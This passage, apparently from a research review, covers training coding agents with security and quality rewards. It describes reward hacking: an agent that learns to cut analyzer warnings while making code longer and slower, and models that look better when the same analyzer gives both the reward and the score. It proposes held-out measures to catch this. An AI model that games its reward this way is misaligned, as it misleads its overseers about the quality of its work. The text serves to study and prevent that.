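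*BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses a style checker and a model's judgement, and deducts points near the offending lines, but its main task is writing single-file web applications. Most published experiments with security rewards also concern functions and short programs. Few experiments have therefore tested whether such rewards would make repository agents' patches safer or faster.

### Checking what the reward doesn't measure

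Of the 124 studies in Kadam's review that retrained a model, only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve, so the rest could have missed trade-offs. For example, a team might reward an agent for avoiding security warnings, and the agent might learn to repeat the same input checks in every function. The tests would still pass and there would be fewer warnings. If the team measured only those two things, it would report a success even though the code had become longer, slower and harder to change.

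Even the quality that the reward targets can look better than it is if the same tool provides both the reward and the final score, as REAL's analyzers did. When Yao and colleagues used security tests as the reward instead of the analyzer, the joint rate on the tasks with 17 weakness types was 31.7% rather than 61.6%. They conclude that the analyzer is the better reward. But the analyzer also determined which programs counted as secure, so the model trained to satisfy it had an advantage. Attacking the finished programs would have been a fairer test.

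In Kadam's experiments, the three techniques that retrained the model clearly beat best-of-n only on the warning counts of the analyzers they had used. On independent measures, they had no clear advantage.

A team that trains an agent should keep some measures of patch quality out of the reward and use them to check the agent's progress. These should be different kinds of measures from those in the reward, because code that satisfies one analyzer will often satisfy another with similar rules. If the reward uses an analyzer and a model's grades, the team could check patches with working attacks, measured workloads and maintainers' reviews. If the reward rises while these results don't improve, the agent is probably learning to score well without writing better patches.

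Keeping the best instruments out of the reward often loses little, because many are too slow or expensive to use on every attempt. A maintainer can't review 16 patches for each of thousands of tasks, but could review a hundred patches from the finished model. The team must also avoid using the held-out results to choose among many versions of the model. Each such choice favours versions that happen to do well on those instruments, so a final comparison needs tasks and reviewers that played no part in the selection.
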